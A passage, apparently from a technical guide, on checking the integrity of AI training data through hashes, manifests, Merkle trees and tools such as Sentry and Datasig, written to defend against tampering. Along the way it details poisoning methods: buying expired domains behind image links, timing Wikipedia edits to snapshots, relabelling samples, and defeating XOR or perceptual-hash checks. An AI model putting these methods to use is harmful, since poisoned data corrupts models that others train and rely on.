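Home-made scripts often have the opposite fault. A script that hashes each file in the folder and looks up its name in the manifest will not detect that shard-04217 is missing, because it only checks files that are present. The table shows the results of applying both methods to the nine failures.

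| Failure | Going through the manifest | Going through the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped shard-04217 | Found | Missed |
| Extra shard-10000 | Missed | Found, if the script reports names without a line |
| Duplicate, shard-00812-copy | Missed | Found, on the same condition |
| Truncated shard-06105 | Found | Found |
| Swapped document in shard-02290 | Found | Found |
| Last year's shard-07730 | Found | Found |
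| Text in shard-03388 poisoned at its source | Missed | Missed |
| Manifest rebuilt without shard-04217 | Missed | Missed |
| Chat logs in an unlisted folder | Missed | Missed |

The safest procedure is to compare the two lists of names first, in both directions, and then hash every listed file.

Some of the tool's options weaken the check. With --ignore-missing, the command neither reports missing files nor fails because of them. GNU intends this for people who downloaded only some of the files on a list. A script that used it to check a whole corpus would not detect the dropped shard.

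A damaged list can leave shards unchecked. By default, an invalid line doesn't make the command fail as long as other lines are valid, so the shard on that line is never checked. With the option --strict, any invalid line causes an error. This option doesn't detect a list that was cut short, because if only 6,000 of the 10,000 lines remain, they still form a valid list. The engineer should therefore also confirm that the list has 10,000 lines.

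The tool can also have bugs. *checksums --check (sha256sum, sha1sum) return file* (Moviuro, 2023) describes a test with three small files, the second of which was overwritten after the digests were saved. Version 9.2 of the GNU tools still printed "OK" for that file, but correctly printed "FAILED" when it came first in the list. Pádraig Brady, who maintains the tools, posted a fix the same day and noted that the exit status had been correct, so automated scripts were unaffected. The printed output would still have misled a person reading it. Scripts should rely on the exit status, and it is worth occasionally damaging a copy of one shard on purpose to test whether the check reports a failure.

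When a shard fails its hash check, the engineer can look up its actual digest in the current manifest and in older ones. If the file named shard-04217 has the digest listed for shard-00812, a retry probably saved the wrong data under that name. If the digest of shard-07730 matches its entry in last year's manifest, the mirror served an old copy. If a file is exactly the right size but its digest appears in no manifest, it is worth investigating further.

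### Hashing only the ends of a file

Reading 5 TB takes time, so some tools read only part of each file. Filoma's "deep" mode combines the file's name, size and modification time with a hash of its first and last 4 KB. In a 500 MB shard, those two samples cover about 0.0016% of the contents. The average document in the example corpus is 5,000 bytes long, so the samples would typically fall within the first and last documents and leave the other 99,998 unread.

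The attacker who rewrote a document in shard-02290 kept the size the same. The edit changed the file's modification time, but anyone with write access can usually reset it. If the attacker did so, the "deep" mode would report no change. That mode is still useful for noticing that somebody mixed up two files or that a mirror served a different version. Catching tampering requires the slower mode, which hashes whole files.

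### Tying digests to names and labels

A check against a set of digests without file names still passes if someone swaps the names of two shards, because both digests are still in the set. The manifest must tie each digest to a full path.

Swapping shards may do no harm if the loader treats them all alike, but *VectraYX-Nano* and Olmo 3, for example, draw on some data more heavily than on the rest. Moving a shard of poor text into the folder for the best text could multiply its weight in training without changing its bytes.

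*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows how much damage changing labels alone can do. The experiment used about 9,600 recordings of vehicles and a small neural network that sorts them by type. Dahme changed the label on 48 truck recordings to "car" without altering the sound files, so hashes of those files would still have matched. Across three training runs, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The result is less surprising given that the training data contained only about 182 trucks, so the attack relabelled about a quarter of them.

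Dahme proposes hashing a sample's identifier, label and file digests together, so that changing the label changes the resulting digest. The fields need clear boundaries, which fixed lengths can provide. If they are joined without boundaries, identifier 12 with label 3 gives the same input as identifier 1 with label 23.

Pretraining text usually has no such labels, but it has fields with a similar role, such as the language, the source and the number of times the loader should repeat a document. The digest should cover these fields too.

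### How finely to hash

A developer can compute one digest for the whole corpus, one for each document, or something in between. Each SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes.

| One digest for each | Digests | Storage | A mismatch narrows the search to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1 | 32 bytes | 5 TB |
| Shard | 10,000 | 320 kB | 500 MB |
| Group of 1,000 documents | 1 million | 32 MB | 5 MB |
| Document | 1 billion | 32 GB | 5 kB |

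(The storage is for the digests alone. Names and other fields make the manifests several times larger.)

Hashing takes nearly the same time at every level because each byte passes through the hash function once. At an assumed 1 GB per second, one processor core would hash the corpus in 83 minutes, the same time it takes to count its documents. With 64 cores, hashing would take 78 seconds, but only if the disks could deliver 64 GB per second, which few storage systems can.

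Hashing speed depends on the hash function and the hardware. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model whose weights they list at 8.6 GB. At the slowest rate, about 0.33 GB per second, hashing the example corpus would take more than four hours. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, so the slowest time was probably for a different hash function.

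Even four hours is short compared with a training run. A run that reads the corpus once over 30 days reads about 2 MB per second on average, which a single core could hash in a small fraction of its time. Hashing takes too little computation to justify doing it only once, when the text arrives, and Gan and Ghodsi argue for a check before every use to guard against insider attacks.

Shard digests are enough if the developer responds to any mismatch by downloading the shard again. Document digests are useful when the shards themselves change. If the developer reshuffles the corpus into new shards, the document digests remain valid but all 10,000 shard digests become useless. After the court-ordered deletion, an auditor can use the document digests, but not the new shard digests, to confirm that the software left every other document unchanged.

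Publishing the document digests lets anyone who holds a text hash it and check whether that exact text is in the corpus. A publisher can use this to look for its articles, but outsiders can also use it to confirm guesses about short private records, such as a name with a phone number.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree gives the developer a single digest for the whole dataset and still lets them find which items have changed. The developer hashes each item, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one digest, called the root, remains.

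Take four shards, 02288 to 02291. Their digests are *L*₀, *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃, and *H* is the hash function. The symbol ‖ means joining two digests end to end. Then

*P* = *H*(*L*₀ ‖ *L*₁)

*Q* = *H*(*L*₂ ‖ *L*₃)

root = *H*(*P* ‖ *Q*)

When the attacker rewrites the document in shard-02290, the change passes upwards like this:

| Digest | Computed from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| *L*₀ | shard-02288 | Same |
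| *L*₁ | shard-02289 | Same |
| *L*₂ | shard-02290 | New |
| *L*₃ | shard-02291 | Same |
| *P* | *L*₀ and *L*₁ | Same |
| *Q* | *L*₂ and *L*₃ | New |
| Root | *P* and *Q* | New |

To locate the fault, a program compares the old tree with the new one from the top down. The roots differ, *P* matches and *Q* doesn't, so the fault lies below *Q*. There, only *L*₂ differs, so the fault is in shard-02290. In a tree over all 10,000 shards, the search takes 14 steps. After a legitimate change, the developer only has to hash the new shard and recompute the 14 digests above it.

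The tree also lets an outsider check one shard without having the rest. Suppose an auditor has the root from a trusted source and receives shard-02290 with *L*₃ and *P*. The auditor hashes the shard to get *L*₂, combines it with *L*₃ to get *Q*, combines *P* with *Q*, and compares the result with the root. If they match, the shard was in the tree, because faking the path would require a collision or a second preimage. The proof for one of 10,000 shards needs 14 digests, or 448 bytes, because 10,000 is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴. The proof for one of 1 billion documents needs 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

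A Merkle root protects only what the developer put into the leaves, the bottom level of the tree. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose Merkle trees for markets in training data. In their general description they hash each document's contents, but the training ledger they describe later builds its root from document identifiers. Unless those identifiers are digests of the contents, somebody could replace the text of every document without changing the ledger's root.

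### Missing items, leaf counts and proofs of absence

A proof that one shard is in the tree doesn't show whether other shards are missing. If the developer builds the tree after shard-04217 has gone missing, the tree has 9,999 leaves, and each remaining shard still has a valid proof. The root commits the developer to this incomplete list.

The developer should publish the number of leaves together with the root, because lists of different lengths can have the same root. When a level of the tree has an odd number of digests, Xu and colleagues duplicate the last one so that every digest has a partner. A tree over three items *A*, *B* and *C* then has the same root as a tree over *A*, *B*, *C* and *C*.

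The same thing happens in the example corpus. Halving 10,000 gives 5,000, 2,500, 1,250 and 625 digests, with each of the 625 covering 16 shards. Because 625 is odd, the program duplicates the last digest, which covers shards 09984 to 09999. A list that contains those 16 shards twice therefore has the same root as the correct list, though it has 10,016 leaves and 1.6 billion extra tokens. Anyone who knows that the tree should have 10,000 leaves can reject the longer list.

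A fixed leaf count also prevents someone from passing off an upper node of the tree as data. The 64 bytes *L*₀ ‖ *L*₁ hash to *P*, so without further rules someone could present them as a document with digest *P*. Adding one marker byte before each leaf and a different one before each upper node, prior to hashing, prevents this directly.

Sorting the leaves of a Merkle tree lets a developer prove efficiently that an item is absent, which an ordinary Merkle tree doesn't allow. Suppose the developer sorts the 1 billion document digests by value before building the tree, and a publisher asks whether an article with digest *x* is in the corpus. If it isn't, the developer sends the largest digest below *x* and the smallest digest above it, with a proof for each. The left and right turns in the proofs reveal the positions of the two leaves. If the leaves are adjacent, such as leaves 700,000,001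 and 700,000,002, then *x* is not in the tree. The two proofs take at most 1,920 bytes. If *x* comes after every digest in the tree, the developer shows the last leaf, and the publisher needs the leaf count to know that it is the last.

This proof of absence works only if the leaves are in order. A dishonest developer could put the article's digest in the wrong place and then present two neighbouring leaves that seem to exclude it, so someone the publisher trusts has to check the order of the whole list once. The proof also covers only the exact text of the article, because a copy with one extra space has a different digest.

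### Data in any order

Training software usually shuffles documents, and several machines may read them at once, so an ordinary hash of the stream would differ on every run even with the same data. A Merkle tree can still check the data if the program knows each document's place in the tree and tracks which ones it has read. A multiset hash is a simpler option that hashes each item separately and combines the results with an operation that gives the same answer in any order. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of copies does.

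XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so any number XORed with itself gives zero. Combining document digests with XOR can therefore miss duplicates, because a pair of identical digests cancels. Suppose three documents have the tiny digests 5, 3 and 14. Their XOR is 8. If the loader also reads an unlisted document with digest 11 twice, the XOR is still 8. Adding the digests and keeping the remainder after division by 16 gives 6 for the three documents and 12 with the two extra copies, so addition reveals the error.

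The flaw is serious for training because, if a run reads the whole corpus twice, every document cancels out and the XOR is zero, whatever the corpus contained. The engineer's chat logs would cancel out in the same way.

XOR is also easy to attack. After swapping in a poisoned document, an attacker can prepare a second version of each of a few hundred other documents, perhaps by adding a space. The attacker then solves a set of linear equations to find which of these documents to replace so that the combined XOR returns to its old value. A computer can do this almost instantly, no matter how strong the hash function used for the individual digests is.

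Lattice hashing, the method Gan and Ghodsi use, replaces XOR with addition. It splits each digest into parts and adds the corresponding parts of all the digests, discarding any overflow:

digest of the collection = *h*(*M*₁) + *h*(*M*₂) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

where *M*₁ to *M*ₖ are the items, *h* is the hash function applied to each, and *q* is the limit at which each part wraps around to zero. Several machines can each keep a sum for the documents they read and add the sums at the end. To delete a document from the record, the developer subtracts its digest.

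Sentry uses 32 parts of 16 bits each, so *q* is 65,536. This leaves a gap because the digests of 65,536 copies of the same document add up to zero in every part. In the example corpus, those copies would make up 65.5 million tokens. Counting the documents as well as adding their digests closes the gap.

The length of the sum also matters, because an attacker who can vary many documents can more easily find a combination of changes that cancel out if the sum is short. Sentry's sum is 64 bytes long. The paper measures its speed but doesn't estimate how hard such a search would be.

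### Sentry

Sentry is a Python library that computes hashes on the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training. Gan and Ghodsi moved the work there because hashing large files on an ordinary processor can slow down data preparation, and because some systems now send data from storage straight to the GPU, bypassing the ordinary processor.

For datasets, each provider computes a lattice hash over all its items and signs the result. During training, Sentry hashes the items of every batch as they reach the GPU, groups the digests by provider, and keeps a running sum for each provider, even when shuffling has mixed their data in one batch. After the last batch, it compares each sum with the signed value. For models, Sentry offers both Merkle trees and lattice hashing. With lattice hashing, it includes each block's position in the input because the order of a model's weights matters.

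Gan and Ghodsi compared the speed of one workstation GPU with that of a 64-core CPU. For models, their fastest Merkle design on the GPU was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the highest figure for SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. The gain for SHA-256 was much smaller, at most 30 times, because the CPU has special instructions for SHA-256.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and HellaSwag, a set of short texts. The complete data pipeline ran up to 27 times as fast for images and 10 times as fast for text. Part of that gain comes from moving the other preparation steps to the GPU, so the share of the pipeline's time spent on checking is more telling. With batches of 32 items, that share fell from 41% to 13% for images and from 76% to 5% for text. Raising the number of providers from 1 to 128 increased checking time by 15%.

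These datasets are small. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 take up about 154 MB uncompressed, and the example corpus is more than 30,000 times as large. The method should scale because the work per document stays the same, but a language model processes text so slowly that an ordinary processor could hash it fast enough anyway. The method's speed probably matters more for images, video and large model files.

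Even on faster hardware, the running sum can't be checked against the signed value until the loader has read every item, so Sentry would detect the rewritten document in shard-02290 only at the end of the pass, after the model had trained on it. The sum also doesn't show which document changed. Checking each shard against its own digest before opening it avoids both problems, and a developer can still keep a running sum as well.

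Sentry computes each digest from an item's raw data. As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, the label is stored beside the digest but not hashed, so Sentry would not detect Dahme's attack on the labels. Their threat model also assumes that the machine running the check can be trusted, and it covers only tampering that happens before the data enters GPU memory.

### Datasig

*Datasig*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool that estimates how much two datasets overlap by comparing a short fingerprint of each instead of the data itself.

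The tool first hashes every item, which turns the dataset into a set of numbers. It then applies MinHash, which in its standard form hashes all the numbers again with another function, keeps the smallest result, and repeats this with other functions. Datasig's experiments used fingerprints of 400 such values. For any one function, the chance that two datasets have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard index, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. The fraction of the 400 values that match therefore estimates the index.

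Trail of Bits tested the fingerprints on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The full training set and half of it have a true similarity of 50%, and the fingerprints gave an estimate of 52.5%. The combined training and test sets have a true similarity of 14.28% to the test set alone, and the estimate was 13%. The company gives an error margin of about 5%, which is consistent with the sampling error expected from 400 samples.

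This is accurate enough to show that two companies trained on largely the same data, or to find out which published dataset an unlabelled copy most resembles, but it isn't an integrity check. If five of the 10,000 shards are missing, the damaged corpus and the full one have a Jaccard index of 0.9995, and the chance that all 400 values agree, making the fingerprints identical, is 0.9995⁴⁰⁰, or about 82%. Duplicates never affect the fingerprints, because the tool treats the dataset as a set.

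Trail of Bits presents the tool as a way to help determine whether a model was trained on poisoned data. It could help if investigators already had the fingerprint of a dataset known to be poisoned, and the developer had used most of that dataset. It is very unlikely to reveal a few planted documents. Adding 1,000 of them to the example corpus would have about a 0.04% chance of changing any of the fingerprint's 400 values, and the single swapped document in shard-02290 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance. A longer fingerprint would be more sensitive, but it would need about 1.5 billion values to have a 95% chance of detecting that one swap, which is more than the number of documents in the corpus.

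## Datasets that are lists of web addresses, and snapshots of sites anyone can edit

The checks described so far apply when a publisher supplies both the files and their digests. Many image datasets contain image addresses instead of the images, because storage is expensive and copyright or privacy law may stop publishers from distributing the images. LAION-5B, for example, is a table of image addresses and captions. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images from the web, so the owner of an address can change what later users download from it.

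Wikipedia snapshots don't change once they are finished, but they are vulnerable while they are being made, because anyone can edit an article in the minutes before the snapshot program copies it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied one attack on lists of web addresses and another on snapshots of editable sites. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what an address returns after the publisher lists it, so later users see something different from what the publisher saw. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before a snapshot. Hashes can stop split-view poisoning but not frontrunning.

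Address lists remain popular. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024. These are downloads of the tables, and probably far fewer people went on to fetch the images. The largest of the datasets, CommonPool, lists 12.8 billion images. LAION's *Open by default* includes a video dataset of the same type, with 1.3 billion addresses.

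### Buying expired domains

Domain names are leased. If the holder stops paying, anyone can register the name and return any file they like from the old addresses. The published list shows which domains are worth buying, but the buyer can't change the dataset's captions or add addresses to it.

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar offered it for sale. They left out names held by squatters, because buying those is slow and expensive. The table shows the results for five of the datasets. The last column is the buyable share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

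| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
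| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but buying expired domains gives control of far more images for the same money in the large recent lists. Even a new list can contain expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images.

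The paper's best-known figure is that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, for $60 a year at July 2023 prices.

This attack harms only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year. They received about 15 million requests a month, including some from web crawlers and other visitors. To exclude these, they counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. Even under this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads. Their server answered every image request with "not found", so nobody received a poisoned image.

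### What a thousand replaced images did

In earlier poisoning experiments, the attacker could write the captions as well as choose the images. Carlini and colleagues used their own copy of LAION-400M to test whether controlling the images alone is enough to poison a model. They chose ten labels, such as "apple", that each appear in at least 1,000 captions of images hosted on cheap expired domains. For each label, they used a single unrelated picture to replace 1,000 images whose captions contained the label. They then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, on the altered data.

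The model gave six of the ten target pictures the label that the attacker wanted. Each attack had replaced only 0.00025% of the dataset. The same training data contained ten other attacks, meant to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, and nine of those succeeded.

The 60% is a rough figure because it comes from ten targets in one trained model. Even if the ten were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 26% and 88%. The experiment also allowed a budget of $1,000 for domains, rather than $60. The $60 buys the cheapest images in the dataset regardless of their captions, while an attacker who wants captions about apples has fewer images to choose from.

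### The search for real attacks

To look for signs that somebody had already done this, the researchers also searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release.

The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions and checked every domain with more than ten images. A search for visible changes found one suspicious domain, owned by a squatter whose server answers every image request with an advertisement. Comparing exact hashes flagged two more, but in both cases the old owner had only let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images. The researchers found no suspicious domains in LAION-400M.

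This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked those two datasets on a large scale. The search could have missed an attack that used only a few images per domain, and it didn't cover the other datasets or the years since.

The search also showed how much the web changes for innocent reasons. By August 2022, 183 million of LAION-400M's images differed from their November 2021 versions. Some of these differences may reflect small variations in processing, since the test was strict and the count was already 175 million in April. Even so, an attacker's changes would have been mixed in with many harmless ones.

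### What strict hash checking costs

Carlini and colleagues propose that the publisher hash each image when collecting it and add the digest to the table. The download program then hashes each file it receives and discards any whose digest differs. To substitute an image, someone who buys an expired domain would need to find another file with the same SHA-256 digest, which is infeasible. The check works if the publisher recorded the digest before the domain changed hands and nobody has tampered with the table.

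The paper's peer reviewers at a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that it was missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade", and that three more datasets had appeared without hashes since the paper's first version. This exaggerates a little, since CommonPool came out in 2023 with a digest for each image. The reply is still a good one, because the protection only helps if publishers include it.

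Publishers also have a reason to leave out the digest, because strict checking can discard most of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared the Conceptual Captions files of 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, had the same digest. The other 1.8 million still online had changed, for example because a site had resized, cropped or re-encoded them or uploaded a sharper version.

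A mismatch is therefore very weak evidence of an attack. If an attacker had bought 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, about one in 5,500 of the changed images would have been poisoned (330 out of 1.8 million).

The problem is probably worse for text. Many web pages contain an advertisement, today's date or a list of recent articles, so the raw page can differ on every visit. Hashing only the extracted article helps, but then everyone has to use the same version of the extraction program, or the digests will still differ.

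### Why perceptual hashes don't stop an attacker

A perceptual hash is a short code that changes only slightly when a picture is slightly altered. A typical program shrinks the picture, drops the colour, and records in 64 bits which coarse patterns of light and dark are stronger than the median. Two pictures count as the same if their codes differ in only a few bits. Resizing and re-encoding barely affect the coarse patterns, so a perceptual check would probably keep most of the 1.8 million changed images. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes.

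An attacker can exploit the same tolerance that lets a resized photograph pass the check. The published table contains the original picture's code, and the program that computes the code is public, so the attacker can start with a poisoned picture and adjust its pixels by small amounts, keeping each change that brings its code closer to the original's. This gradual approach fails with SHA-256, because a nearly identical file has a completely different digest.

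Perceptual hashes are still useful for sorting accidental changes. The squatter's advertisement would fail such a check, and a photograph at half its old size would pass. A fuzzy fingerprint for text, such as the MinHash values that Datasig uses, has the same strengths and weakness. A page with one false sentence added would have almost the same fingerprint as the original.

LAION-5B offers another soft check because its table includes a score for how well each caption fits its image (Beaumont, 2022, *LAION-5B*). LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28. A user who recomputed the score after downloading would probably notice an unrelated picture captioned "apple". But the model that computes the score is also public, so a careful attacker could tune the picture to pass.

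### What to do when an item doesn't match

Suppose the developer had received the example corpus as a list of 1 billion addresses with digests, and its documents had changed at the same rate as Conceptual Captions. About 333 million documents would match their digests, 121 million would be gone, and 545 million would still be online with different content. Some mismatches come from broken connections, so the program should fetch mismatched items again before anyone decides what to do with them.

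Discarding whatever still doesn't match is the easiest policy, because a program can do all of it without human judgement. An attacker who buys a domain can then only cause a deletion. Here, the policy would remove two-thirds of the corpus, leaving about 333 billion tokens. The remainder may also be unrepresentative, because it favours sites that nobody maintains any more. The developer has to log every discarded item in the removal record, or the next completeness check will show 667 million unexplained losses.

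An archived copy can replace some of the data that would otherwise be discarded. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that subtly alters training images to make classifiers worse, recommends keeping a known-clean canonical copy and comparing the training data's hashes with that copy's hashes. When the publisher's digest is available, a copy from any source is as good as the original if its digest matches. Without a digest, the developer has to pick the capture closest to the original date and trust the archive.

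But most address lists exist because the publisher couldn't afford to store the content or wasn't allowed to share it, so a full archive is often unavailable. A page's owner may also have removed it deliberately, for instance to protect someone's privacy. Restoring it from an archive would defeat that purpose, even if the archived copy matches the digest.

The developer can also accept the new content after a review and record its digest as a new baseline. This makes sense for pages that are supposed to change, such as documentation or a corrected news article, where the new version may well be better. It is also the only way to keep an item that no archive holds. But reviewing the 1.8 million changed images of Conceptual Captions at five seconds each would take 2,500 hours.

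The method Carlini and colleagues used to look for attacks can reduce the number of domains that need review. They inspected a domain closely only if its content and ownership had both changed, which left three domains in Conceptual Captions, few enough for one reviewer to check in an afternoon. This rule misses attackers who break into a site without buying it and those who have owned it from the beginning.

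The new digest is only as trustworthy as the judgement of the reviewer who accepted the item, so the developer should keep the old digest beside it, with the date and the reason for the change.

General web text is plentiful, so discarding is usually the sensible default. Searching archives is worth the effort for scarce material, such as text in a small language, where losing two-thirds would be a serious problem.

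### Hashes of the wrong thing, and hashes that nobody checks

LAION-5B contained hashes when it came out in 2022, but they didn't cover the images. Beaumont's list of columns includes no digest of the image file, and the hash he mentions covers only the address and caption, to join one table to another. If the buyer of an expired domain replaces a picture, this hash stays the same because the address and caption haven't changed. A user who saw that the dataset "has hashes" could easily have assumed that they would detect the replacement.

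PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of celebrity faces, published hashes of their images. But neither came with an official download program, so people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but the PubFig script required the user to run a separate program. Most people who downloaded these datasets therefore got no protection from the hashes, even though the file they used to download the images contained them.

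More datasets have published image hashes since then. Carlini and colleagues report that after they contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 digests of their images, among them Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. In *DataComp* (2023), Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' paper as their reason for publishing a SHA-256 digest for every image in CommonPool. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the cleaned Re-LAION-5B of 2024 also lists a hash of each image file beside its address.

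The details of LAION's hashes matter, though. LAION dates them to March 2023, a year after the dataset's release. If it computed them from a fresh download, then any image that somebody replaced during that year has the replacement's digest on the list. LAION also describes them as MD5 hashes, where Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256. MD5 wouldn't stop a site owner who had prepared two colliding pictures before LAION hashed the first. (LAION later used the same hashes to find the links to suspected abuse material.)

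Checking has improved less. About three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from one program, img2dataset, so its default settings determine what most users do. Carlini and colleagues added an option to verify SHA-256 digests, but it is still off by default in version 1.47.0, according to the manual, PyPI's *img2dataset*. The manual recommends the check to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are fine apart from slight changes.

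By default, the program computes a SHA-256 digest of each image it downloads and saves the digest with the image's other details. This sets a new baseline from whatever was downloaded, so a poisoned image gets a digest too. Someone who later finds a complete column of digests might reasonably assume that the download had passed a check, although no comparison took place.

The program also shrinks images to 256 by 256 pixels before saving them. The publisher's digest was computed from the original file, so it won't match the saved image. The original has to be checked against that digest while it is still in memory, and the developer then needs a separate digest of the resized file to detect later changes in storage.

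Carlini and colleagues say that LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Users understandably leave the option off, since checking hashes could discard two-thirds of the images in an older dataset and no attack is known.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Editors usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. But in 2022 the snapshot timetable was predictable. Snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several copies of the snapshot program ran in parallel, each working through its share of the articles in order of article number. The start time was public, and the speed hardly varied between snapshots. If the last snapshot had begun at midnight and reached an article at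 14:10, one that began at 00:30 would reach it at about 14:40.

The snapshot doesn't record when the program copied each article, but an attacker can estimate the time from the public edit history. It lies between the last edit the snapshot contains and the first one it lacks, and edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval further. Carlini and colleagues estimated this way when an article was last copied to within 27 minutes on average, and predicted when it would next be copied to within about 30 minutes in most cases.

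They then measured how long bad edits survive, using the edit history from January 2021 to June 2022. About 32% of the edits that editors undid had lasted for more than an hour. From these figures they estimated how many articles an attacker could poison:

share captured = average over all articles of (1 − *r*) × (1 − *l*)

Here *r* is the chance that someone undoes the edit before the latest time the program could have copied the article, and *l* is 1 if the edit comes after the earliest such time and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier raises *r*, but editing later makes *l* more likely to be 1. The best compromise gives a result of 6.5%.

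The estimate is conservative about timing, because it counts every edit that might have been too late as too late. It also allows only one attempt per article. But it leaves out rate limits and bans, which would stop most people from making thousands of bad edits in a day, and it uses the best timing, chosen with hindsight. The researchers made no edits themselves, so the survival times come from ordinary vandalism, and a plausible false statement would probably last longer than an obscenity.

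The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single bad edit gets into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how the paper describes it. Poisoning that share would take a bad edit to every article. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 15,000 edits to get 1,000 into the snapshot, or fewer if they chose articles that hardly anyone watches.

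Smaller editions are often easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and run more regularly. Among 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English. The median was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

Poisoned text can get into shard-03388 if a page contains a bad edit when the snapshot is taken. An editor may undo the change five minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it. Every digest of the snapshot includes the bad edit, so the developer's copy still matches.

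### Random order and a holding period

Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies to Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and its researchers acknowledged the problem.

One defense is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. The attacker then can't tell when the program will reach a given article and has to keep the bad edit in place all day. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a copy made at a random moment would have a 2.5/24, or about 10%, chance of including the edit. According to the paper, this would protect 89.5% of articles.

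The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the attack on the unprotected system, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The 6.5% is a lower bound, calculated by counting every doubtful case against the attacker, and the 10% wasn't adjusted this way. Under the old order, an attacker who knew the copying time to the minute would succeed almost every time. The random order makes it impossible to know the time that precisely. The defense works less well if the attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

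The other remedy is a holding period. Wikimedia would take the snapshot, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime before releasing it. Of the bad edits that editors eventually undo, they undo about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would reduce the share of these edits left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%. The corrections have to come from trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the day to undo good edits. A one-day delay has almost no effect on a training run, so this looks like the better of the two remedies.

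Neither remedy helps much with an article that nobody reads, where a bad edit can survive for months. Both also depend on a moderator recognising the edit as bad, which is hard if the attacker makes small changes that look reasonable to a person.

A developer can impose a holding period without Wikimedia's help because the edit history is public. A week after the snapshot, a program can find articles whose last edit before the snapshot was undone soon afterwards, and replace each with the version before that edit. The developer then hashes the corrected text and logs the replacement, as with any other deliberate change.

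Developers can't clean Common Crawl's snapshots by applying moderators' corrections, because the web as a whole has no moderators. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This might work for the caption of a famous photograph, but most web pages exist in only one place, so the rule would discard them along with the poison.

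## Signed records through filtering, deduplication and tokenisation

After a developer fetches the text and records its digests, the developer's own software changes the text. Deduplication and filtering remove documents, some programs cut passages from those that remain, and the tokeniser converts the words into numbers. Every shard then has a new digest, even when the processing is correct. The developer can still use the old digests to check whether the input was intact, but not to distinguish a correct output from a damaged or poisoned one.

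Hashing the output only sets a new baseline, so if the filter program crashes halfway through a shard, the damaged output becomes the reference. For each stage, the developer needs a record that ties the output to the input.

### One record per stage

Suppose the developer of the example corpus puts it through another round of cleaning, first deduplication and then quality filters, before tokenising it again. The record for the deduplication stage might look like this (with the digests cut to four characters):

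| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | Root digest a41f, 10,000 shards, 1,000,000,000 documents |
| Code | Digest of the program and of the software environment it ran in |
| Settings | Similarity threshold, random seed, rule for choosing among copies |
| Output | Root digest 7c09, 7,499 shards, 749,900,000 documents |
| Removed | Digest of the removal list, 250,000,000 entries |
| Run | Date, machine, exit status, error messages |
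| Signature | Made with the key of whoever ran the stage |

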